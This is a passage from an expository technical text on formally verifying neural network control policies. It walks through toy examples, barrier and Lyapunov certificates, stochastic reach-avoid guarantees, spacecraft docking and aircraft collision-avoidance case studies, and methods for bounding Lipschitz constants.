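One remedy is to combine several steps before drawing a box. Two rotations by 45° make one rotation by 90°, which maps the square to itself, so a verifier that bounds two steps at a time finds no growth. For a neural network policy, the verifier unrolls the loop. It treats k steps as one function containing k copies of the network and propagates bounds back to the starting state, which preserves some of the links between steps. But the function gets larger with every step, and errors in linear bounds build up with depth, so unrolling helps only for a limited number of steps.

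Taylor models keep the links in a more compact form. A Taylor model of a function f is a polynomial p and an interval I such that f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in the starting set. The verifier writes each later state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small remainder, which preserves the link between them. In the rotation example, the polynomial is the rotation itself and the remainder is zero. In general, wrapping affects only the remainder. POLAR-Express also reduces this effect by multiplying out the linear maps of several layers before it computes an interval.

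A polynomial can also approximate a ReLU unit more closely than a line can. On the interval from −1 to 1, the upper line lies up to 0.5 above ReLU(z), while the quadratic ((z + 1)/2)² lies at most 0.25 above it. Shifting the quadratic down by 0.125 brings it within ±0.125 of ReLU(z). In the toy policy, the quadratic terms of the two units cancel, leaving u = −0.6x ± 0.15. This bounds the next state within ±0.70, compared with ±0.85 using the linear bounds.

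In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, POLAR-Express's advantage was clearest on the largest systems. On a quadrotor model with 12 state variables, it proved the property in about nine minutes, and none of the other tools succeeded. The sets computed by CORA, one of those tools, did not contain the simulated trajectories, so they were not over-approximations. The simulations were therefore enough to show that CORA was not sound on this task, although simulation cannot prove that a verifier is sound.

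Another task was to keep a spacecraft below a speed limit while it approached a docking point. POLAR-Express proved this for 120 steps in 45 seconds, and CORA and a third tool, JuliaReach, were slightly faster. Verisig 2.0, which also uses Taylor models, returned "unknown" after 55 minutes. The proofs cover only the first 120 steps, and only starting positions in a square two units wide, about 25 units from the target along each axis, all with the same velocity.

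### Invariant sets and barrier functions

Sometimes one step of a reachability calculation is enough to prove safety for all future steps. In the toy system, the enclosure after one step from [−1, 1] is [−0.85, 0.85], so a system that starts in [−1, 1] never leaves it. A set that the closed loop never leaves once inside is called an invariant set. If an invariant set contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, the system is safe for unlimited time, and the proof needs only one copy of the policy and the dynamics.

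The set of all safe states is often not invariant. For example, a car that has not hit an obstacle may already be going too fast to stop in time. If d is the car's distance to the obstacle, v its speed and a its maximum braking deceleration, the car needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. The designer therefore has to look for an invariant set within the states where v² ≤ 2ad.

A barrier function describes such a set with a formula or a network. Let g(x) be the next state, and let B be a function of the state such that

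B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state,

B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state,

B(g(x)) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0.

If there is a disturbance, the last condition must hold for all its permitted values. A trajectory starts with B ≤ 0 and each step preserves this, so by induction B ≤ 0 at every step. No unsafe state satisfies B ≤ 0, so the trajectory never reaches one. For the toy system, B(x) = |x| − 1 meets all three conditions.

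In continuous time there is no next state, so the condition limits how fast the function may change. Li and colleagues use a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and require

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some α > 0. The state may move towards the boundary, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. A trajectory that starts with h(0) > 0 satisfies h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt), which is never zero. The same inequality can also be used to correct a policy's actions at run time.

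The hard part is finding the function. For simple systems an engineer can write it down, but for others it is often a second neural network, which a verifier checks after training. If the check fails, the policy may still be safe, because a different function might have worked.

### Lyapunov functions

Lyapunov functions prove stability. In discrete time, V is a Lyapunov function for a target state x* on an invariant set S if

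V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else in S,

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S,

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value, so it tends to zero. If V is continuous and S is closed and bounded, the state must then approach x*, since V stays above some positive number everywhere outside a small neighbourhood of x*. Every state in S therefore belongs to the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system is sure to settle at its target.

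For the toy system with V = x², x halves at each step without disturbance, so V falls to a quarter of its value. With disturbance, |x| becomes at most 0.5|x| + 0.05. This bound is smaller than |x| exactly when |x| > 0.1, so V decreases there. Closer to zero, a disturbance can push the state outwards, but never beyond |x| = 0.1.

A level set of V consists of the states where V is at most some constant c. For the toy system, every level set with c ≥ 0.01 is invariant. If one of these sets contains the starting states and no unsafe ones, it proves safety. For example, with an obstacle between 0.4 and 0.6, V = x² proves safety for starting states with |x| < 0.4.

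Li and colleagues give a general condition for disturbances. Suppose that

V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w),

where ψ(w) is never more than v. If V(x) ≤ ρ, the next value is at most (1 − κ)ρ + v, which is no larger than ρ as long as v ≤ κρ. In the toy system, (0.5x + w)² ≤ 0.5x² + 2w², so κ = 0.5 and v = 2 × 0.05² = 0.005. The condition holds for every ρ of at least 0.01, which is again the level set |x| ≤ 0.1.

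### Checking a level set over a box

Level sets are usually round or irregular, so a verifier that works on boxes needs the level set as part of the condition. Checking the decrease of V over the whole surrounding box instead is often too strict, because V may fail to decrease in the corners even if the level set itself is fine. For a box R and a level ρ, Li and colleagues have the verifier check that every x in R satisfies

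V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in R.

States outside the level set satisfy the condition automatically. For a state x in R with V(x) < ρ, the second alternative must hold, so the next state has a value below ρ and lies in R. The part of the level set inside the box is therefore invariant, and V decreases along every trajectory in it. Without the requirement that g(x) stays in R, a step could leave the box and reach a state where the condition has not been checked.

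The target state causes a numerical problem because both sides of the inequality are zero there, so even a tiny error in the bounds prevents a proof. One solution is to allow a small tolerance. For continuous-time systems, Li and colleagues leave out a small level set around the target and prove that every trajectory from a larger level set enters it in finite time. They also check that the motion never points out of the box wherever the larger level set touches the box's surface.

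### Random disturbances

If the disturbance is random, V may rise on an unlucky step, so the condition has to concern its expected value. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale for this purpose. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never more than its current value, like the money of a gambler in a fair or unfavourable game. Let p be the required probability of reaching a target set without first entering the unsafe set. The function V must satisfy four conditions:

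- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 on the starting states.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe states.
- Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 at each step.

For p = 0.9, V has to rise from 1 to 10 before the system can be unsafe. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 coin, cannot go into debt, and stops on reaching 10. If the game never favours the player, the chance of reaching 10 is at most one in ten, because a higher chance would leave the gambler with more than 1 coin on average. By the same argument, V reaches 1/(1 − p) with a probability of at most 1 − p. V also can't stay below this level forever without the system reaching the target, because its expected value would keep falling by ε and eventually become negative. The system therefore reaches the target before it can become unsafe with a probability of at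 least p.

The probability that a certificate guarantees depends on the function chosen as well as on the system. Suppose that w in the toy system follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The system starts with |x| ≤ 0.3, the target is |x| ≤ 0.1, and states with |x| > 1 are unsafe. The function V = (x/0.3)² is at most 1 at the start and above 11.1 in the unsafe states, and its expected value falls everywhere outside the target. This proves that the system reaches the target without entering an unsafe state with a probability of at least 91 per cent. With V = (x/0.3)⁴, the expected value still falls, and the guarantee rises to 99.2 per cent. The true probability is much closer to 1, since leaving the safe set in a single step from |x| = 0.3 would take a disturbance of 17 standard deviations.

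This guarantee lasts until the system reaches the target, however long that takes. It can therefore hold even though a system with normally distributed noise must eventually leave the safe set. If the target set is empty, the same conditions (with ε = 0 allowed) would prove safety forever, but no function satisfies them for the toy system with this noise.

Žikelić and colleagues trained policies and certificates together on three tasks. They checked the expected decrease on a grid of states and used limits on how fast the functions can change to cover the states in between. The highest probabilities they could prove were 93.3 per cent for a linear system with two variables, 92.1 per cent for balancing a pendulum and 90.4 per cent for steering around two obstacles. A simpler method, which built a certificate for reaching the target before considering the unsafe states, gave 83.4 and 47.9 per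 cent on the first two tasks and no bound on the third. These figures are lower limits, and the policies may fail much less often. Still, a bound of nearly one failure in ten would be too weak for most systems that carry people.

### The spacecraft docking study

Certificates have also worked on a harder problem with a learned policy. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, studied a two-dimensional docking problem in which a 12-kilogram spacecraft has to dock with another. The state consists of two coordinates and two velocities, and the policy sets two thrusts of up to 1 newton each. The speed limit tightens as the spacecraft approaches its target. At a distance of d metres, the limit is 0.2 + 0.002054d metres per second, or about 0.22 metres per second at 10 metres.

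Before attempting a proof, the researchers trained networks of several sizes with ordinary reinforcement learning and simulated each on 4,000 random starts. Almost all of them learned to dock, but how often they kept to the speed limit varied widely. Networks with two layers of 64 units kept to it in every run, compared with 92 per cent of runs for two layers of 200 units and 5 per cent for two layers of 32. Even 4,000 runs without a violation rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 1,300, with 95 per cent confidence.

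For the proof, the researchers chose a policy with two layers of 20 units and a certificate network V with two layers of 30. The certificate combines the barrier and Lyapunov conditions. For constants β < α and ε > 0, it requires

V(x) ≤ β for every starting state,

V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state,

V(g(x)) ≤ V(x) − ε whenever V(x) ≤ β and x is not in the goal.

Along a trajectory, V starts at β or below and keeps falling, so the spacecraft never reaches an unsafe state. If m is the lowest value of V, then V can fall for at most (β − m)/ε steps, so the spacecraft must reach the goal by then. The researchers used the verifier Marabou to search for states that violated the conditions, and retrained both networks on points near these states until Marabou found no more.

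This alone was not enough. One of five attempts succeeded within 12 hours when starting positions were up to 1 metre from the target along each axis, and none succeeded when that limit was 2 to 5 metres. Two changes made the problem manageable.

One of them, called filtering, sets V to a fixed low value in the goal and a fixed high value in the unsafe states, and uses the network everywhere else. The condition on unsafe states then holds automatically, and the network no longer has to learn a sharp change at the edge of each region. With filtering, all five attempts succeeded for 1 metre and for 2 metres, two of five succeeded for 3 metres, and none succeeded for 4 or 5 metres.

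The other change is to compose several certificates. A first policy and certificate cover starting positions up to 3 metres away. A second policy starts from up to 5 metres away, and its goal is any state the first certificate covers, including states in which the spacecraft is moving. Further policies extend the range in the same way, and a simple rule switches from one to the next. With five stages, Mandal and colleagues proved docking and compliance with the speed limit for all starting positions up to 11 metres away along each axis. They report that this took a little over nine hours, counting only the fastest of five runs at each stage.

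In a random system, composing stages would weaken the guarantee. If five stages each succeed with a probability of at least 95 per cent, the guaranteed probability that all five succeed is only 77 per cent. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) applies the supermartingale argument to policies composed in this way.

The result is strong for a learned policy, but it applies to a simplified task in which the spacecraft always starts at rest. The original benchmark had starting distances of up to 150 metres and a network with 256 units per layer. The proof also covers only the moments at which the policy acts, not the motion between them.

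The guarantee that the spacecraft will dock is also weaker than it sounds. The researchers set ε, the minimum decrease per step, to 10⁻⁷, so a certificate that ranged from 1 to 0 would allow up to ten million steps. In simulation, policies of similar size took 50 to 60 steps on average. The decrease is also about as small as the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers near 1, which leaves almost no room for rounding errors.

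### What did not work for docking

A companion paper, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024), describes the alternatives that the team tried and reports that reachability analysis gave no useful guarantee. The team could not find a forward sequence of enclosures that ended inside the docking region, and when they worked backwards from that region, they could not make the earlier sets large enough. They also could not use unrolling, because it would have taken at least 50 copies of the network.

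They also divided the state space into cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another if at least one state in the first could reach the second in one step. If the arrows formed no loops and never led out of the region, every path would have to end at the goal. But the team found loops even after making the cells smaller, and every cell had some path out of the region. Many of these paths are not real, because the method does not record where each state came from, as with the boxes in the rotation example. An arrow from A to B and another from B to C may belong to different states in B, so the spacecraft might never go from A through B to C. In one example, the spacecraft moved towards the goal for three steps, and then the path switched to states with the opposite velocity.

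A fourth method, k-induction, partly worked. It proves a property over k steps from an arbitrary state, instead of one step from a certified set. The team proved that after some number of steps, either the distance to the target or the speed has decreased. They divided the state space into 71 regions, with positions up to 25 metres away along each axis, and needed between 1 and 12 steps per region. Since the speed can't decrease forever, the spacecraft must eventually move closer to the target.

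This does not prove that the spacecraft docks. The team would also have to show that a spacecraft moving towards the target keeps getting closer, which they left to future work. The argument also requires the property to hold in every state the spacecraft visits, but the team checked only a limited region and did not show that the spacecraft stays in it. The paper's abstract presents the result as a way of verifying "liveness properties", which require that something good eventually happens, but only the certificates prove docking.

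### Aircraft collision avoidance

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks show why closed-loop proofs are needed. The original design stored its advice in tables that took up over 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers, so 45 networks totaling about 3 megabytes replaced them. Verifiers have since proved many properties of single advisories, but *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) pointed out that there was still no proof that the aircraft would never collide.

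Researchers had already used reachability analysis to prove two simpler systems safe. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) introduced these systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, as open-source examples modelled on early versions of the real systems. The proofs do not carry over to the ACAS Xu networks because VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS are only imitations.

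Those networks satisfy many properties of single decisions, but they turned out to be unsafe in the loop. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions and rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the network, which left a finite number of cases to consider. They assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow each advisory instantly and manoeuvre ideally, and an intruder that flies straight. A failure under these assumptions is more informative than a proof of safety would have been, because the real system has to cope with these easy conditions as well as harder ones.

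Checking single decisions can be enough if the property is sufficiently strong. In the toy system, any action with |1.1x + u| ≤ 0.95 keeps the next state within [−1, 1], whatever the disturbance. Once we prove this by hand, the verifier only needs to show that the policy always chooses such an action. The linear bounds from the previous section prove that it does, since they place 1.1x + u within ±0.8.

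*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies this idea to vertical collision avoidance. Earlier work had used a logic for systems with continuous motion to prove that a whole range of advisories is safe. The verifier then only has to check that the network's advisories fall within this range, without analysing the aircraft's motion again. This check can cover unlimited time and all states from which a collision is still avoidable. Earlier closed-loop tools could not do this, because their approximation errors forced them either to leave out some of these states or to accept actions that make a collision unavoidable.

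## Lipschitz conditions

Žikelić and colleagues covered the states between their grid points with Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast a function can change. A number L is a Lipschitz bound for a function f if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of f. The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a vector, for example by its length or by the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

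The constant is global if x and y can be any two inputs, and local if they must come from a stated region. The function x² has no global constant because it keeps getting steeper, but between −1 and 1 its constant is 2. A function that jumps has no finite constant on any region around the jump. A ReLU network has a global constant because it consists of finitely many linear pieces that join without gaps. The toy policy equals −0.6x everywhere, so its constant is 0.6.

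### From finitely many points to every point

Suppose we want to prove that g(x) ≤ c for every state x in some region. The covering argument needs three premises:

1. At each of finitely many points, g is at most c − m, for some margin m > 0.
2. Every state in the region lies within a distance r of one of these points.
3. L is a Lipschitz bound for g on the region.

The safety property is g(x) ≤ c, where g has Lipschitz constant L. If g is at most c − m at every checked point, and every x is within distance r of a checked point, then g(x) ≤ c − m + Lr. The property therefore holds everywhere if Lr ≤ m.

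The third premise is usually the hardest to establish. A program can search for places where g is steep, but the steepest slope it finds is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L, and the proof requires an upper bound. If the designer knows the system only through measurements, L is an estimate, and the proof is no more reliable than that estimate.

In the toy system, let g(x) be the largest absolute value that the next state can have, and let c = 1. The maximum of g is 0.55, at x = ±1, so the margin is at least 0.45 everywhere and a radius of 0.45/L is small enough. The number of points then depends on how we bound the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop, next x = 1.1x + u + w. The simplest way is to add 1.1 to a bound on the policy's Lipschitz constant, and the standard bound, explained below, is 1.2.

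| Bound on the closed loop | L | Radius | Points on the interval | Relative grid size in six dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 plus the standard policy bound, 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.196 | 6 | 9,500 |
| 1.1 plus the true policy constant, 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.265 | 4 | 1,500 |
| True constant of the whole loop | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 1 |

The number of grid points in n dimensions grows with Lⁿ. Raising the Lipschitz constant L from 0.5 to 2.3 hardly matters in one dimension, but in a six-dimensional system with the same margin it multiplies the number of points by 4.6⁶, or about 9,500.

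Even the policy's true Lipschitz constant gives a bound of 1.7 instead of 0.5, because a Lipschitz constant measures the size of a change and not its direction. Adding 1.1 and 0.6 covers the case where the policy pushes the state outwards, but the actual policy pushes it back. Linear bounds avoid this error because they keep the sign of the slope. The error also compounds over time, since the constants of successive steps multiply. After ten steps, the bound of 2.3 grows to about 4,100, although two undisturbed trajectories have moved a thousand times closer together. Lipschitz bounds are therefore most useful for conditions on a single step, such as the decrease of a certificate.

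A verifier can also check fewer points by using the margin at each point instead of the smallest margin overall. At x = 0 the next state is at most 0.05, which leaves a margin of 0.95. With L = 0.5, this margin covers a radius of 1.9, so checking this one point proves the property for the whole interval.

### Computing a bound for a network

The standard bound multiplies the norms of the weight matrices. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU unit never increases the distance between two inputs, so

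L ≤ ‖W_n‖ · … · ‖W_2‖ · ‖W_1‖.

The first layer of the toy policy turns x into the pair (x, −x), which multiplies lengths by √2. The second layer, with weights −0.6 and 0.6, multiplies them by at most 0.6√2. The product is 1.2, twice the true constant, because the bound treats both ReLU units as active at once.

Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, as Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, note, so practical methods look for better upper bounds. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, improve the product in two ways. They give an example with two inputs, a and b:

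output = ReLU(4a − b) + 2·ReLU(b − a).

Here size means the sum of absolute values. Changing a by 1 changes the inputs of the two units by 4 and 1, a total of 5. The output layer multiplies a change by at most 2, so the product of the norms is 5·2 = 10. But the factor of 2 applies only to the second unit, and the factor for the first is 1. A weighted norm that counts changes in the first unit at half weight lowers the bound to 4·1 + 1·2 = 6.

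The other improvement uses the identity ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|. Effects with opposite signs can cancel in the linear half. If both units were linear, the output would be (4a − b) + 2(b − a) = 2a + b, which has a constant of 2. Averaging 2 and 6 gives a bound of 4, which is the true constant because the output changes by 4 per unit of a when only the first unit is active.

LipSDP, which *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced, uses more information about each unit. If the input of a ReLU unit changes by p, its output changes by some q that has the same sign as p (or is zero) and is no larger, so

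q² ≤ pq.

The method multiplies each unit's inequality by a non-negative weight, adds the results, and looks for weights that make the sum imply ‖change in output‖² ≤ γ‖change in input‖², so that √γ is a Lipschitz bound. Finding the smallest γ means solving a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a certain matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. The same approach works for other activation functions whose slope stays between two known values, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains.

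According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), LipSDP gives the tightest bounds of any method guaranteed to run in polynomial time, but it scales much worse than the product of norms. Xue and colleagues reduced the computation it needs, especially for deep networks, by splitting its large matrix condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones, which does not loosen the bound.

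None of these methods improves on 1.2 for the toy policy. If x changes by d, the inequalities allow ReLU(x) to change by d and ReLU(−x) by −d at the same time, which would change u by −1.2d. But the first change requires a positive x and the second a negative one. A verifier that splits the interval at zero finds the correct constant, 0.6, on each half. Local constants combined with branch and bound can therefore succeed where a global bound can't.

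### Building a small constant into the network

A designer can enforce a Lipschitz bound through the network's structure, rather than compute the constant after training, by using layers that never increase distances and multiplying the network's output by the desired bound. *Spectral normalisation* produces such layers by dividing each weight matrix by its norm. This is simple but restricts the network more than necessary. For a network shaped like the toy policy, limiting the product of the norms to 1.2 allows an actual slope of only 0.6.

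Orthogonal layers use matrices that preserve lengths. Training can adjust any square matrix P freely, and the layer uses

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where A = P − Pᵀ,

which preserves lengths for every P. Sandwich layers place the nonlinear function between two matrices and limit the combination as a whole, so individual matrices can have norms above 1.

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, compared Lipschitz-bounded policies on two tasks, the first of which was to swing up a pendulum and hold it upright. A policy built from sandwich layers with a Lipschitz bound of 4 earned an average reward of −157, against −153 for an unconstrained policy. When the researchers delayed the sensor readings by a tenth of a second, or altered them by up to 0.11 in the most harmful way they could find, the bounded policy could still hold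 the pendulum upright but the unconstrained one could not. Tightening the bound to 3 made performance worse.

On the video game Pong, spectral normalisation never produced a winning policy with a Lipschitz bound of 20 or less, while sandwich layers worked with a bound of 10. The spectrally normalised networks had actual Lipschitz constants far below their bound, so they were much more constrained than the designer intended. The bound guarantees that a small sensor error causes a limited change in the network's output, but only the experiments suggest that the pendulum stays up.

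### Early guarantees

Learning methods adopted Lipschitz conditions because they need some limit on how fast the dynamics can change between states. Without one, observations in one state give no information about neighboring states. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) assumes Lipschitz dynamics and a statistical model with reliable error bounds, and considers only policies with a given Lipschitz bound. The closed-loop dynamics are then Lipschitz too, and the method can check that a Lyapunov function decreases across a level set.

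Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, certified whole families of policies. As a simple illustration, suppose the next state is 0.9x + u, so the system settles at zero without control, and the policy outputs zero at x = 0. If the policy has Lipschitz constant L, the magnitude of the next state is at most (0.9 + L)|x|, so every policy with L < 0.1 is stable. Jin and Lavaei set lower and upper limits on the slope of each action with respect to each observation. They then used a semidefinite program to check whether every policy within these limits keeps the ratio of output energy to input energy finite. The result still applies while the policy is learning, as long as the policy stays within the limits.

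Jin and Lavaei rescale the policy's weights when its Lipschitz constant exceeds a limit. If a three-layer network's constant is 8 times the limit, for example, they halve the weights in every layer. They tested the method on aircraft flying in formation and on frequency control in a power grid.

Their theorem requires the linear part of the system to be stable without the policy, which excludes the toy system. A Lipschitz bound alone could not establish stability there, because a policy that always outputs zero has a constant of 0, so it satisfies any Lipschitz bound, yet it lets x grow. Bounds on the slope that take its sign into account would be enough. Without disturbance, any policy that outputs zero at x = 0 and has a slope strictly between −2.1 and −0.1 stabilises the toy system.

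### Why demanding probabilities need steep certificates

The certificates of Žikelić and colleagues guaranteed success with a probability of little more than 90 per cent. The covering argument explains why it was hard to go further. Let V be a reach-avoid supermartingale, and let L_V, L_f and L_π be the constants of V, the dynamics and the policy. If a state is within τ of a grid point, then:

- the two actions differ by at most L_π·τ;
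- the two state-action pairs differ by at most (L_π + 1)τ;
- the two next states differ by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ;
- the values of V there differ by at most Kτ, where K = L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1).

The verifier therefore requires the expected value of V after one step from the grid point to be more than Kτ below the minimum of V over the surrounding cell.

For a required probability p, V has to rise from 1 to 1/(1 − p). If D is the shortest distance between the starting states and the unsafe ones, then

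L_V ≥ (1/(1 − p) − 1)/D.

For p = 0.9 this is 9/D, and for p = 0.999999 it is 999,999/D. The certificate is steep only near the unsafe states, but using a global constant requires the same fine grid everywhere.

Badings and colleagues avoid most of this problem by training a network to represent the logarithm of the certificate. The logarithm only has to rise from 0 to ln(1/(1 − p)), so the lower limit on its Lipschitz constant is 2.3/D for p = 0.9 and 13.8/D for p = 0.999999. The exponential of this network satisfies the original conditions, so the guarantee is the same. An error of Kτ in the logarithm multiplies the certificate by e^(Kτ), so the absolute error is small wherever the certificate is small. In one of their examples, with p = 0.9999, using the logarithm allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension.

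The verifier refines the grid only where necessary. If a condition fails at a grid point itself, a finer grid cannot help, so the verifier returns the point to training as a counterexample. If the condition fails only because of the allowance Kτ, the verifier splits that cell and no others.

The table gives average times on one graphics card, for networks with three hidden layers of 128 units. A result counts only if at least eight of ten runs finished within 30 minutes. For the earlier method, the researchers used their own implementation of the approach of Žikelić and colleagues.

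| System | State variables | Earlier method: highest probability proved | New method: highest probability proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9%, 699 s | 99.9999%, 42 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | None | 99.9999%, 175 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 80%, 721 s | 99.9999%, 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 80%, 252 s | 99.9999%, 137 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | None at 90% or above | 99.9999%, 454 s |
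| Planar robot | 3 | None | 99.99%, 400 s |

The logarithm contributed more than the tighter Lipschitz bounds. Alone, it reached 99.9999 per cent on three of the four systems with two variables, while the tighter bounds alone never did. The harder layout needed both. Speed was the main reason for not using a more exact method to compute the constants. The weighted norms took 0.2 seconds, while LipBaB, a solver whose bound improves the longer it runs, usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a better one.

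A guaranteed failure rate of one in a million is a big improvement on one in ten. The guarantee applies to a policy that the learner may have altered, and to a model with bounded random disturbances. The number of state variables remains the main obstacle. On a system with four, the method proved a 99.99 per cent guarantee within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs.

### Using curvature to reach more dimensions

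Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, went up to eight state variables. They train a policy and a Lyapunov function together, both with built-in Lipschitz bounds, for continuous-time systems with bounded disturbances. The verifier must show that some function Φ is never negative, for example the amount by which V falls faster than required. For a box with centre m and half-widths v, the covering argument gives

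Φ(x) ≥ Φ(m) − K‖v‖,

where K is a Lipschitz bound for Φ. If Φ is smooth, its slope at the centre gives a better bound:

Φ(x) ≥ Φ(m) − |slope at m|·v − ½H‖v‖².

H limits the curvature, so it is a Lipschitz bound for the slope. Halving a box's width divides the last term by four. In the worst case, locating the minimum of Φ to within δ in n dimensions takes a number of boxes that grows like (1/δ)ⁿ with the simple bound, but only like (1/δ)^(n/2) with the curvature bound. The built-in Lipschitz bounds keep H small enough to be useful, even in networks with several layers.

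The policy and the norm in the decrease condition are not smooth, so Wei and colleagues expand the smooth parts separately and combine the bounds. This condition is the slowest to check. The times below are for checking it on a graphics card, using a two-layer Lyapunov network.

| System | State variables | Bound on the policy's constant | Simple bound | With curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 38 | 0.17 s | 0.71 s |
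| Unicycle following a path | 2 | 3 | Not reported | 1.9 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | 12.5 | Not reported | 1.3 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 84 | Over 4 h | 13 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 24 | Not reported | 506 s |
| Robot arm | 8 | 3 | Over 12 h | 9.5 h |

The simple bound was faster on the pendulum because each box took less computation, but it did not finish on systems with four or more variables. The robot arm results show that using curvature makes it possible to handle more variables, though the number of variables still limits verification.

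The proofs cover less than the table suggests. For the cart and pole, the verified invariant set fills about 5 per cent of the box of states under study, though this is more than the 0.2 per cent for a standard linear controller. The algorithm also reports success once it locates the minimum of Φ to within 10⁻⁶, even if that minimum could be slightly negative. For the three largest systems, the required rate of decrease near the target is smaller than this tolerance, so a run that ended this way would not rule out a very slow rise in V.

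Reducing the Lipschitz constant of the Lyapunov function V from 1 to 0.5 also cut verification time for the robot arm from 9.5 to 5.1 hours. But multiplying V by one half also halves its constant, without strengthening the result. Wei and colleagues point out that, with a fixed tolerance, the speedup from this rescaling comes from a loss of relative precision. The covering argument depends on the ratio of L to the margin, so a smaller constant helps only if the margin does not shrink with it.

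### When a smaller constant makes the loop worse

A Lipschitz constant that is too small can make it impossible for a policy to be safe. In the toy system, the action at x = 1 must be at most −0.15, since otherwise a disturbance of 0.05 pushes the next state above 1. At x = −1, the action must be at least 0.15. The action therefore has to change by at least 0.3 over a distance of 2, so every policy with a Lipschitz constant below 0.15 is unsafe.

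Even among safe policies, the one with the smallest constant is not always the least sensitive to sensor errors. Let u = −kx, with k between 0.1 and 1.1, and suppose every reading is wrong by up to e. Each step adds an error of up to ke to the state, and the loop multiplies earlier errors by 1.1 − k. In the long run these errors add up to at most

ke/(k − 0.1).

The total error is 1.2e for k = 0.6 and 3e for k = 0.15. The policy with the smaller k reacts less to each error but corrects the consequences more slowly. Above k = 1.1 the policy overcorrects and the total error grows again, reaching 20e at k = 2. Barbara and colleagues also found that an intermediate bound worked best for their pendulum.

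In *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021) obtain a robustness guarantee for the whole closed loop. They combine the Lipschitz bound with a limit on how far the learned policy departs from the expert's, and they assume that some Lipschitz policy can stabilise the system. Their analysis and experiments also suggest that policies that perform better with accurate readings are less robust to false ones. This doesn't contradict the toy calculation, which measures only the long-run error and ignores control effort.

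The constants in the table for the Lyapunov functions show how much control some systems need. Wei and colleagues set them to match or slightly exceed the reaction of a standard linear controller, which meant 84 for the cart and pole. With that bound, a sensor error of 0.01 could change the force by up to 0.84 newtons. They suggest filtering the measurements before they reach the policy, but a proof for the complete system would then have to include the filter's dynamics.

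### Policies and value functions that jump

Some good policies have no finite Lipschitz constant. The best way to swing up a pendulum with limited torque is to switch abruptly between pushing in opposite directions. A policy that chooses from a list, such as the five advisories of ACAS Xu, also jumps whenever the highest-scoring option changes, even though the scores themselves are Lipschitz. The covering argument doesn't apply directly to such policies, and the methods of Badings and colleagues exclude them by assumption.

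Some tasks require a discontinuous policy. Suppose a robot must get past a post, and passes on the left from some starting positions and on the right from others. If the dynamics and the policy are continuous, the robot's position at any later time varies continuously with its starting position. From some starting position between the two groups, the robot must therefore pass on neither side, so it either hits the post or never gets past. A continuous policy can still be safe by stopping the robot, but it cannot reach the goal from every starting position. Smoothing can give a discontinuous policy a finite Lipschitz constant, but it changes what the policy does near the discontinuity.

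The functions that describe which states are safe can jump too, and here it is easier to remove the jump. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, study value functions that are positive exactly where some policy can reach a target safely despite the worst disturbance. Their example is the system

next x = 1.01x + 0.01(u + d), with |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.5,

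which must get below −1 without falling to −2. From any safe start below 0.5, the policy can push x down to the target. From 0.5 or above, the worst disturbance prevents this. The usual value function scores the best moment of the whole trajectory, however late it comes. Just below 0.5 the value is about 0.5, because the system eventually gets well inside the target. At 0.5 it drops to −1.5.

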